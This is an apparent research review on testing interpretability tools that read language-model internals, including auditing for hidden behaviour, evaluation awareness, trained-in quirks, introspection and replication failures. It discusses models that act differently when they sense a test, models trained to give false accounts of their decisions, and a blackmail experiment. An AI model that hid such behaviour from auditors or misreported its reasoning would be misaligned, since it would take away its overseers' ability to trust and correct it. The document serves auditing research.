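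To check for false positives, the commenter removed the hints from the questions but kept the labels from the hinted versions, so there was no hidden behaviour left to detect. The lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659), which the commenter describes as "at chance". The comment doesn't name the measure. If it is AUROC, another name for AUC, chance is 0.5 and the whole interval is above that.

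In that case, the lens was picking up something about the questions themselves. For example, the model may follow hints more often on difficult questions, and the readout may reflect that difficulty with or without a hint. Some of the 0.746 could then come from recognising questions on which the model tends to follow hints. Running the word-count baseline on the same questions without hints would show whether its score also comes partly from the questions themselves.

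The commenter also reports that the signal survived when they removed the model's written reasoning, because the lens still scored 0.620, compared with 0.59 after removing random stretches of text of the same length. Both scores are far below 0.746, and 0.620 falls within the interval for questions with no hint. If the scores are comparable, little of the signal may have remained.

### When does asking the model count as evidence?

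If a model's own account is the baseline, we need a way to judge that account. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adopts four criteria from earlier work by Jack Lindsey. Accuracy means that the report correctly describes the internal state. Grounding means that changing the state would change the report. Internality means that this influence runs through the model's internals, not through text that the model has already written and can reread. Metacognitive representation means that the model internally represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just translate the state into words.

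After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. This answer matched the altered state, although it was wrong about the passage, and the swap showed that the answer depended on that state. But the question was about the passage, so the answer is no evidence that the model represented anything about itself.

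The faithful explanations in Pando are accurate by design, which is enough for predicting decisions. But they may not be grounded, because a model could learn the decisions and the matching explanations separately. If researchers changed the part of the model that uses the logging field, the explanation might still cite logging and so no longer describe how the model decides.

Zou and colleagues designed a task that can test most of the criteria. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers either add a concept vector to its state at one of them or change nothing. The model must then give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text is identical in both cases, so it contains no clue. The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't draw on anything it has already written.

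Guessing uniformly among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Qwen3 4B found the right position on 54% of trials, Llama 3.1 8B on 44% and Gemma 3 12B on 66%, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Random vectors of the same size produced scores below 10%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. Putting the concept words into the text without injecting anything also produced low scores, so the concept's wording doesn't explain it either.

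These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on an arbitrary concept, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best on separate data. False alarms were also common in some versions. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the trials with no injection. On most of those trials, an auditor who trusted its answer would have believed in a change that hadn't happened.

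It is harder to tell whether the models meet the metacognitive criterion. Critics cited by Zou and colleagues suggest that a model may only be detecting that something is unusual, or that an injection may make it more likely to say yes. The second objection is weaker here because the model must choose a position. Zou and colleagues found that a small group of attention heads, which move information between positions, affects whether the model reports a change. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers restored the first group to its normal state, the model made fewer position reports, even if the later heads still carried information about the position. This suggests that the report isn't a direct translation of the injected vector, but it doesn't show that the model represents the change as something happening to itself.

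A model that can report its internal states may still have learned not to. The introspection task tests whether a model can report these states, and the unfaithful condition in Pando shows what happens when training rewards a false account.

### When no single output reveals the behaviour

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write Python type hints (notes on the kind of value a variable holds) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of being evaluated. The use of type hints still differed between test-like and ordinary contexts, by 7 points in their main model and 65 points in a smaller one.

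A reader would find nothing suspicious in these transcripts one at a time, but could find the difference without looking inside the model by counting type hints in answers to matched test-like and ordinary prompts. A fair black-box baseline therefore has to include comparing answers across prompts as well as reading them individually.

The same applies to whether a user's opinion changed a model's answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, an unreviewed blog post by jaisood, tests two published systems that turn internal states into text. Their readouts described the pressure the user had applied and the model's answer, which are both already in the transcript, but did not show whether the pressure had changed the answer. A researcher can often find that out by removing the user's opinion from the prompt and running the model again.

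Both black-box tests require the auditor to know what to vary. In a coding agent's log with thousands of tokens, an auditor may have no idea whether to look for a hint, an opinion or a sign of testing. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the J-lens as most useful at this stage, for generating hypotheses more than for confirming them. He was impressed by Opus 4.5's readout on the fabricated search results, which suggested that the model took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to slip it instructions. Nanda says he would not have thought of this on a first reading.

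To test that kind of usefulness, it would be better to give auditors the same transcripts and the same amount of time, give only half of them the lens, and count how many in each group come up with the right explanation. Asking readers to confirm a suggested explanation would underrate the lens, because prompt injection may seem obvious from the transcript once somebody has suggested it.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

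Many of these comparisons rely on model organisms. *AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours from flattery to secret loyalties. Zhong and colleagues object that auditors can question these models without limit and often get them to reveal the behaviour directly.

The training itself may also make a behaviour easy to find, and limiting the questions doesn't help with that. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 versions of two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to have one of three harmless quirks. The quirks were treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the topic was military.

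They used seven training methods. Most were forms of fine-tuning after the model's normal training, on example conversations, documents about the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, they rebuilt a stage of OLMo's original training that used pairs of answers, and worked the quirk into that data. They also made 96 more models by distillation, training each on the outputs of a model that already had the quirk.

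A stronger quirk is easier to find by any method, including reading the output, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also gave ordinary outputs to a language model that hadn't been told about the quirk and asked it to work out what was unusual, but it nearly always failed. It did better on one group of OLMo models with the submarine quirk, and the researchers left that group out of their main results. A benchmark needs this kind of check to rule out the elicitation confounder.

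They then tried four white-box methods, including the J-lens. The clearest results are for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors.

| Models tested | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk built into the original training stage | 10.8% |
| All distilled models | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

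The quirks are the same in each row, and the models show them about equally often. A researcher who tested activation oracles on one kind of model could report a success rate several times higher than a researcher who chose another. Szablewski and colleagues found similar trends when they tested the J-lens on a smaller set of distilled models.

Training order made little difference in the one family where it was varied, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance in a particular training run. But no simple rule predicted which models would be hard. Mixing unrelated text into the training data clearly lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and changed it little in the other four, although one might expect the added text to hide a quirk. The ranking of training methods also differed between quirks and between the two base models.

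Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on unnatural data leaves traces that interpretability methods can detect, and that a distilled model doesn't inherit these traces because it learns the quirk from another model's ordinary outputs. Nanda raises a related concern that narrow training can make a model represent the topic all the time. If "submarine" appears in a lens readout on prompts about gardening, that is a sign of the training. A behaviour that developed naturally might leave no such sign, even if it were just as strong.

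Each J-lens score was the total probability the lens gave to the relevant words among its top 100, as picked out by a language model that knew the quirk. The score measures whether a word like "submarine" was in the list, but not whether an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have noticed it. The main tests also compared each model with its original version, which made quirks easier to find, but auditors of a large commercial model often have nothing suitable to compare it with.

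The models are tiny and the quirks harmless, so we can learn little about deception in a large model from the exact percentages. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes another collection of deceptive models and judges them too toy-like for the results to transfer. This is also a reason to doubt good results on model organisms. Small changes in how researchers made these models altered the scores a great deal, and a naturally deceptive model probably differs from a model organism by more than that.

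Adding models to a benchmark with known answers doesn't necessarily broaden the evidence. Pando has 720 models, but they all come from the same base model and fine-tuning procedure. They give a precise estimate of how well RelP works on models made that way, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work on others.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many ways, including distilled ones, and matching the models on how often they show the behaviour. Researchers can also hold out a training method, as they would a task family. For example, they could choose the J-lens layers and word lists using models fine-tuned on conversations, then report the score on distilled models alongside the score of someone who had only the transcripts.

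## Do the results hold in other models and for other researchers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from Claude models and from the team that built the J-lens. Other researchers can't repeat those experiments because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so they use open models. This usually means changing the model, the code and the prompts at once. A successful replication is then good evidence that a finding is general, but a failure is hard to interpret because any of those changes could have caused it.

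### Eleven experiments on three models

In the broadest replication, Wang and Reid rewrote eleven families of experiments from the original study and ran them on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. The other two are looped, which means they pass a text through the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a core of four layers, 16 times in these experiments.

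Three of the families use swaps, and the table shows how often these succeeded.

| Experiment | What counts as success | Claude (original) | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | The new item is among the top five answers | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Two-hop questions | The answer fits the new intermediate concept | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Flexible generalisation | The answer fits the new country, month, animal or number | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

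For flexible generalisation, the agreement goes beyond the totals. As on Claude, both looped models failed on all 48 trials with number words and did best on countries, with 33 successes out of 48 for Ouro and 12 for Huginn. (The Qwen run stored only the total.)

Doubling the strength of the swap raised Claude's success rate in the original study, but cut Ouro's successes from 73 to 14 out of 192 and Huginn's from 25 to 2. A strength tuned on one model could therefore produce a false null result on another.

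### Why each model passes different experiments

A swap can only work if the model does the reasoning that the swap is meant to redirect. Without any swap, Qwen answered 63% of the two-hop questions correctly, Ouro 48% and Huginn 28%. Dividing the swap success rates by these figures gives about 82%, 60% and 20%. This correction is rough, because the model must also know the right answer for the new concept. The corrected rates suggest that differences in two-hop ability explain some of the gap between the models, but Huginn still does much worse than the others.

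The looped models also differ in where a swap can take effect. Ouro largely recomputes its intermediate results on each pass. When Wang and Reid applied the flexible-generalisation swap on the second pass alone, 21% of trials succeeded, compared with 38% when they applied it on passes two to four. On the failed trials, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 and then fell to 44 by the last pass, while the original answer returned to first place. Swapping on the last pass alone succeeded on 25% of trials. By then the original answer was already in first place, and the swap usually couldn't displace it.

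On Huginn, a lens works only within about two repetitions of the layer it is aimed at, and swaps have the same limit. Swapping only in the last of the three windows the researchers used produced exactly as many successes as swapping in all three. This could help explain why Huginn does so well on verbal report and so badly on two-hop questions. A late swap can still change the word the model is about to say, but by then the model may already have used the intermediate concept to find its answer. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third of the 16 repetitions. Wang and Reid don't test this explanation directly.

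In the introspection experiment, the researchers injected a concept and asked the model what it was thinking of. Ouro gave the concept as its top answer 31% of the time. Huginn ranked none of the 97 concepts in its top 100, and Qwen failed too. Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to its training, which required it to produce a usable prediction at the end of every pass. Such training may help, but Claude also reported injected concepts, so the training can't be necessary if Claude is a standard transformer, as they assume. With only one model of each kind, we can't separate the effect of this training from the models' other differences.

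The models also responded differently to blended inputs. Qwen switched sharply from one reading to the other, with a transition width of 0.10. Ouro's width was 0.55. Huginn's was 0.76, close to the 0.8 we would expect from a model that just passed the mixture on. Ouro's width fell to 0.20 after further training on reasoning examples, so the width can change even when the architecture doesn't.

### Results that came from the instrument

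Wang and Reid traced several results to their tools rather than the models. When they spread four lenses across Huginn's depth, the model seemed to accumulate concepts as it went on, and 32 layers seemed to contain none. When they added twelve more lenses so that every layer was close to a target, no layer was empty, and the number of concepts stayed roughly level through the middle of the model. The uneven spacing of the lenses had caused the apparent accumulation.

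Other results depended on how the researchers turned lens scores into a list of concepts. One method takes the eight highest-scoring words. The other looks for a small combination of J-lens vectors that best reconstructs the state. Only 7–24% of the words on either list were on both. On a prompt about the largest land animal, the first method suggested that concepts the model never mentioned faded in Qwen's last layers, from 0.96 for every spoken word in the middle layers to 0.24 near the end. With the second method, the ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.33. Another result was that Ouro's middle layers held more concepts in total than its other layers. When the method changed, they held more only when concepts were counted per layer.

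Their ablation results matter most for automatic tasks, where the evidence is often an intervention that changed nothing. Removing one concept's direction on Ouro's second pass left all 42 of its correct answers intact, but removing the ten directions that best reconstructed the state left only 6. As a control, the researchers removed ten random directions on every pass where they intervened, and 37 answers survived. Someone who tested only one direction might have concluded that the model didn't need the J-space content of the second pass. On Qwen, 72% of correct answers survived removing one direction and 64% survived removing ten, compared with 97% in the random control.

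Swaps can also fail because of their timing. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), which describes a tool for reading and editing the residual stream, the model answers "due" when asked for the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" gives "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18, the lens doesn't show the words, and from layer 21, information from the original word has already reached later tokens. For the pair "comfortable" and "unfold", the lens shows "comfortable" only after that information has moved, so the swap doesn't work at any layer. A researcher who tried only this pair could easily conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

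Null results are hardest to interpret when they involve content the model is only holding in memory. Wang and Reid gave the models lists of words to remember and could recover only 0.7 to 2.4 words at a time, compared with about 25 concepts in the original study. Using the reconstruction method roughly doubled these numbers, so they reflect the limits of the measurement method more than the models' memory. The original number may also be too high, since some of the 25 concepts are redundant, as Dehaene and colleagues point out.

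Wang and Reid argue that the lens can't detect content that isn't currently influencing the next token. This seems too strong. The lens matrix is an average over other texts and doesn't change with the prompt, so the lens should detect an idle concept if the model stores it along the same direction as when it is active. In the original study, the lens found words that the model had picked but wasn't yet supposed to reveal.

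### Nanda's replication on the same Qwen model

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* includes another replication on Qwen3.6-27B, which Neel Nanda ran with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They made their lens from 25 samples of text and wrote new prompts suited to Qwen's abilities.

Nanda says his team reproduced the core claims, but the individual results are mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on verbal report, and telling the model what to think about worked moderately well. The multilingual and typo tests succeeded. Nanda also counts the association test as a success despite its low scores, because only one word counted as correct for each prompt and other relevant words ranked much higher. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thinks could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

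The two-hop result is the most important of these. In Nanda's test, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. In the original study, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which was the main evidence that the intermediate's vector didn't just contain the answer. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs with closely related vectors, such as France and Paris. Wang and Reid's 52% success rate on the same model doesn't resolve the disagreement, because they don't compare it with swapping the answer.

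Nanda found the original experiments on multi-step reasoning, poetry and arithmetic especially convincing, but these are the ones his team struggled to reproduce. His confidence seems to come mostly from Anthropic's results on Claude. He also says he already suspected models had such a working memory and didn't need much evidence to be persuaded.

He is less sure about some of the paper's other claims, and thinks the finer details of how the J-space is organised may not generalise between models. He is also cautious about the blackmail experiment, in which ablating words such as "fake" made the model attempt blackmail more often. The ablation may just have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next. He expects the lens to produce many false positives in audits.

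Nanda's team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readout when Qwen processed ambiguous text, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The original study had not described this. When the team steered the model away from these tokens, it tended to miss the pun and praise eggs as a breakfast food. English has no single token for this idea, so an English-based readout could miss it. The result is preliminary because the team chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent, and ablating them had little effect.

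### The lens that lost on GPT-2

The failed replication on GPT-2, a LessWrong post, tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 60 prompts. The logit lens gave the model's own next token a median rank between 1 and 43, depending on the layer. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers, with median ranks in the thousands in early layers and between 5 and 38 in the last two. The post reports that the J-lens won at one of 23 layers on GPT-2 medium, but the ranks it gives for that layer (221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens) look like a narrow loss.

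A coding error is unlikely to explain this. Replacing the lens matrix with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched a numerical check to within about one part in a million.

A better explanation is that the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against reading its output as a prediction of the next token. In Wang and Reid's tests on Qwen, a lens spanning 39 layers agreed with the model's final prediction only 2% of the time, yet it still produced "Italy" when the model was asked about the currency of a country shaped like a boot.

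*JLence*, the independent reproduction on small models, directly compares the J-lens with the logit lens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens at predicting the next token in the middle layers. But on a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between second and fourth in layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle of the model. This is only one prompt, but it shows that a lens can be worse at next-token prediction and still be much better at finding a fact the prompt doesn't state.

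The GPT-2 post also includes a fairer test of how much probability each lens gave to each of the next five tokens of the text. The J-lens should do well here, since it is meant to find words the model may output later, but it trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. A gap of 8 nats means the logit lens typically gave the right token about 3,000 times as much probability as the J-lens did.

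This measure penalises misplaced confidence as well as poor ranking, though. Spreading probability evenly over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give each one a log-probability of about −10.8 nats. The J-lens could have beaten that only if the logit lens had typically given the right token a probability above about 6%, even five positions ahead, which is implausible for such a small model. The J-lens therefore probably did worse than an even guess, because it put most of its probability on the wrong words. That is a defect, but we can't tell from it how highly the J-lens ranked the right words.

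The choice of fitting data mattered more on GPT-2 than on Claude, where leaving out the first few tokens of each sample made no meaningful difference. On GPT-2, leaving out the first 32 tokens cut the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still performed worse in the comparison at every layer. GPT-2 small has a few dimensions with extreme values, which may distort the averaged Jacobian.

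The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which it failed entirely on other models, such as BLOOM and OPT, so a ranking of the two lenses on GPT-2 may not hold on other models.

The post's most useful lesson is that a lens can score well on average rank by favouring common tokens, even if its predictions no longer depend on the prompt. When the post's author set all but the largest 1% of the lens matrix's entries to zero, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but its top prediction across all 60 prompts was always one of nine generic filler tokens. None of the GPT-2 tests used a latent fact or an intervention, so they provide little evidence about the J-lens's main claims.

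### Testing other kinds of content

Some researchers have applied the lens to new models to ask different questions. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* (2026), a forum post, reports that the J-space accounted for 6.1% of concept vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, close to the original 6–7%. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the post used the top 200 Jacobian directions, while the original used combinations of 16 J-lens vectors. Using combinations of up to 50 vectors, Wang and Reid found that the J-space's share of ordinary states varied much more across models, from 4.3% on Qwen to 21.5% on Ouro.

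Gurnee and colleagues had acknowledged that a list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. For example, the same concepts appear whether a model is planning to deceive its user or the user is planning to deceive it. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this limitation in *A Bag of Concepts?*, using Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. A probe using the full residual stream identified who did what to whom almost perfectly, but a probe using only the J-space component did worse than one using a random subspace of the same rank.

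Ablating the ten most active lens directions specifically damaged Gemma-3-27B-IT's ability to track these roles, but not that of the other two models. The same experiment can therefore give different results in different models, although the researchers can't tell whether size or instruction tuning explains the difference here.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that process images as well as text. Across several model families, they found that the concepts in the readout depended on the question and that changing those concepts affected later reasoning. The same words tended to rank highly for every image until Huang and Wang adapted the lens by subtracting an average state, so their results support the general approach more than the original settings.

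### Which replications tested automatic tasks?

Nanda's review lists no test of automatic tasks. Wang and Reid included two experiments on selectivity, but measured only what the lens detected and did not report whether a swap left the model's continuation unchanged.

In the line-length experiment, only Ouro showed the original pattern. The lens found the character count every time the researchers asked the model for it, but only 9% of the time when they didn't. On Qwen and Huginn, the lens found the count only 9% of the time even when they asked. An empty readout on an automatic task means little if the lens also can't find the content when the model has to report it.

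For language, Wang and Reid looked for a different pattern from the one in the original study, and their result doesn't reproduce the original finding. On Qwen, the name of the language always appeared in the readout when it was relevant to the task and never when it wasn't, which they count as evidence of selectivity. In the original study, on Claude, the name appeared about equally often in every task, and the contrast came from the swaps.

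Of these replications, only *JLence* reports interventions on automatic tasks. It is an unreviewed code repository whose author worked from a blog post's description of the method. The author claims to have reproduced five of six findings, but one of the five is a check that the code works, and another is a set of examples that the author calls anecdotal. A third is a swap from France to China that changed answers about capitals, languages and currencies. In two of the three models, the same swap also made the model stop giving Berlin as the capital of Germany, so its effect wasn't specific to France.

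In *JLence*, the Spanish-to-French swap turned the continuation into French, but the selectivity finding did not replicate. Removing part of the J-space from Gemma-2-9b reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for removing random directions. *JLence* concludes that the J-space has no special role in reasoning at this scale.

On automatic tasks, however, performance fell by 17.4% with the J-space ablation and by 42.9% with the random one. The J-space ablation therefore damaged reasoning about twice as much as automatic tasks, while the random ablation damaged automatic tasks more than reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but the repository's summary gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so the result is weak evidence either way.

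## What should be fixed before the test is run?

The *JLence* ablation results for Gemma-2-9b support opposite conclusions. Removing part of the J-space harmed reasoning only slightly more than removing random directions did, so the J-space seems to do nothing special. But it also harmed reasoning roughly twice as much as it harmed automatic tasks, which is the selectivity that Gurnee and colleagues describe. A researcher who sees the results before choosing a comparison can pick either one.

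A pre-specified criterion is a rule for success or failure that researchers write down before they see the test results, so that they can't choose the rule afterward. Preregistration means putting such a rule on a public, dated record, as medical researchers do for clinical trials.

### Nine things to write down

A plan for testing an interpretability claim should fix at least nine things. Leaving any of them open can produce a false success, even if the researchers act in good faith.

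| What to fix | How a free choice can manufacture success |
|---|---|
| The claim | After a failed swap, "the model uses this content" becomes "the model sometimes uses this content", which hardly any result could contradict |
| Task labels | Tasks that resist the swap become "automatic", and tasks that follow it become "flexible" |
| Layers and token positions | The best of 60 layers looks good even if the method finds nothing |
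| Intervention strength | Researchers raise it until the reports change, then lower it until the continuations survive |
| Word lists | Words join the list because they appeared in readouts of the test prompts |
| Exclusions | "The model misunderstood this prompt" removes more failures than successes |
| Baselines | A control that is too gentle makes any intervention look specific |
| Thresholds | A 55% success rate becomes "reliable" once the result is 55% |
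| What counts as failure | A swap that works is evidence for the claim, and one that doesn't work was "too weak" |

The claim needs the most thought, because its prediction has to differ from those of rival claims on at least one test prompt. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could be responding to doctors or to men, and no sentence from that data can show which. Researchers who call it a doctor neuron should predict, before the test, what it will do on a sentence about a female doctor.

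Choosing the wrong layer has already produced a misleading result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a comparison of refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Researchers added harmful content to each model's internal state or removed it, then measured the imbalance between the two effects. At layer 16, the models' imbalances differed by 1.03, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, which suggested that Llama's refusals were unusually hard to undo. But Llama's decision was already fixed before layer 16. At layer 12, where changes could still affect both models, the difference was only 0.26.

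The same research program got a misleading result because it had no baseline. Steering Llama along a "harmfulness" direction had seemed to reverse 23% of its replies, from refusing to complying or the other way round. When Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test and also steered along random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction reversed none of the replies, while some of the random ones reversed more than 80%.

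### How far can free choices move a result?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a model that carry out a behaviour. The study used GPT-2 small on a single task, working out which person in a sentence receives something. It varied seven choices, including the metric, the size threshold and the ablation method, and took every option from a published implementation. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about how many components carry out the task and whether they are in early, middle or late layers.

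Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of results) placed the computation in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late layers. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. Drawing a new sample of prompts made almost no difference, so a researcher who checked stability only that way would probably have been reassured.

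The exclusions had a large effect too. Under the size rule, 52% of the combinations had no circuit and were discarded, but the share was only 0.3% for one metric and 78% for another. As a result, the metric that lost 0.3% supplied more than half of the results instead of the intended quarter. Mahale had fixed the rule before seeing any circuits and reported the imbalance. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the circuits could have used it to decide which metric dominated the results.

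Even the comparison with chance depended on how it was set up. With all sizes pooled, statements based on the discovered circuits were less consistent than those based on random circuits of the same sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits disagreed on 27% of pairs and the random ones on 42%. Circuit discovery therefore does find something, but a plan that specified only "a comparison with random circuits" would have allowed either result.

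These exact rates come from one small model and one task, so they may not apply elsewhere, but experiments on model behaviour show the same problem. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 reasonable versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. Researchers who can't justify a single setting can plan to run several, as long as they list them all in advance, say how they will combine the results, and report every result.

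### Why set a threshold in advance?

Interpretability papers often make claims such as "this attention head continues repeated sequences". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that a sceptical reader can't tell from such a claim whether the researcher found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. If the claim must meet a numerical threshold and misses it, the researcher can't quietly replace it with a more modest one, and others can see where it fell short and investigate why.

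McCann applied this to a description of a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. One threshold required the KL divergence between the description's output probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two are identical, to be at most 0.0001. The result was 0.000174. McCann kept the threshold, reported a near-miss, and traced most of the discrepancy to the model's count of unclosed brackets.

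The description passed the other three thresholds, but those passes are very weak evidence for it. One threshold required its weights to match the trained model's, which was guaranteed because the description was the trained model itself with some weights rearranged and labelled. The other two required the predicted effects of interventions to have a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects. The planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five models. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measurements by mathematical identity, apart from rounding, and the correlations rose above 0.999. McCann acknowledges this and treats the passes as checks of the arithmetic. When McCann tested the predictions on other trained copies of the model, where they could be wrong, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

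A threshold is useful only if a false claim would fail to meet it, and researchers can check this before the main test. For example, McCann made a decoy by blurring the trained model's output for bracket depth. The decoy's KL divergence was 977 times the real model's.

Choosing the threshold is harder. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, calculated one by simulating what the data would look like if the claim were false. Merin wanted to know whether a model had computed an intermediate sum or only held a mixture of the inputs from which a probe could work out the sum. The highest score among 420 simulated mixtures was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to 0.30. None of 420 fresh simulations reached that threshold. This method is much better than picking a round number, although, as Merin acknowledges, real models may mix their inputs in ways the simulations don't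 cover.

Often the threshold can't be calculated. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests calling a circuit stable if the versions found in at least 100 resamples of the data have an average overlap above 0.8, but stresses that this figure is tentative. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) says some thresholds, such as how well steering has to work, may depend too much on the case for a general rule. It recommends guidelines that ensure minimum practices and estimate the uncertainty where researchers can't follow them. An arbitrary threshold does less harm if it is set in advance than if it is chosen afterwards, because a reader who disagrees with it can apply another to the reported numbers.

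### Do papers say what would count against them?

Lee and colleagues argue that to guide the repair of a model, a claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. More generally, they want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. For example, they rate probing as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. These ratings apply to whole families, so a particular study could do better or worse.

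*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether individual papers that make causal claims state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports the claim. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that the model uses "spider" to count legs only if the swap doesn't also bring in "6".

They examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None tested whether its assumptions could be false, and three partly examined what would follow if they were. Five treated a good score on some measure, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were about the failures of existing methods.

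Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so we can't use the counts to estimate how common the problem is. They also had two people code thirty papers, and report that none had a section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue, so they couldn't tell what sections a paper had. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26). The evidence therefore comes mainly from the first ten papers, which are enough to show that influential work can be published without a statement of its assumptions.

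Their remedy could go at the top of a test plan. Researchers would say whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and number the assumptions. For each assumption, they would give a test, or at least say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumption fails.

### The case for leaving researchers free

Nobody could have preregistered most of the interesting findings about the J-lens. Neel Nanda's team found Chinese tokens for "what does this mean" on ambiguous text by looking through readouts, not by following a plan. The field's standards are still evolving, as Barez and colleagues note, and a rule adopted too early could hold back better methods.

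A plan can also be wrong. Merin preregistered a rule for deciding whether a model uses an intermediate sum, and the rule returned "not used". The rule compared the sum's direction with the direction for a difference, which turned out to be a weak comparison. Comparing it with random directions instead changed the verdict to "unclear", so a reader who saw only the planned verdict would have been too confident.

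Vaccaro argues that selective publication is a worse problem when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and publish one. Economists who use language models as experimental subjects object that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published version will reproduce its result without revealing the others. This seems right to the extent that readers rerun only what was published, which is usually all they have time for.

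The best way to avoid losing discoveries is to explore and confirm on separate data. Researchers divide the task families into two sets before anyone looks at a readout. They can try any layer, word list or hypothesis on the first set, then write the plan and run it once on the second. If it fails and they revise the method, the second set has become exploratory too, and they need new task families to test the revised method.

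When an early test failed its positive control, Merin used the data already collected to find out why, designed a replacement, froze it, and evaluated it only on fresh controls. The paper labels its analyses as preregistered, exploratory or post hoc, so the revised interpretation of the intermediate sum appears alongside the planned one.

Separate data requires writing twice as many families, and for rare behaviour there may not be enough material to divide. An auditor with one transcript of attempted blackmail can only explore, and should present the result as a hypothesis. Researchers could also explore widely and register only the version that worked, so Vaccaro asks them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering.

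### "No effect" needs an upper bound

The prediction for automatic tasks is that an intervention changes nothing, and a small study can easily seem to confirm it. If a swap leaves all *n* continuations unchanged, the exact two-sided 95% interval for the true rate of change runs from zero to

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Trials with no change | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37% |
| 11 | 28% |
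| 36 | just under 10% |
| 72 | just under 5% |

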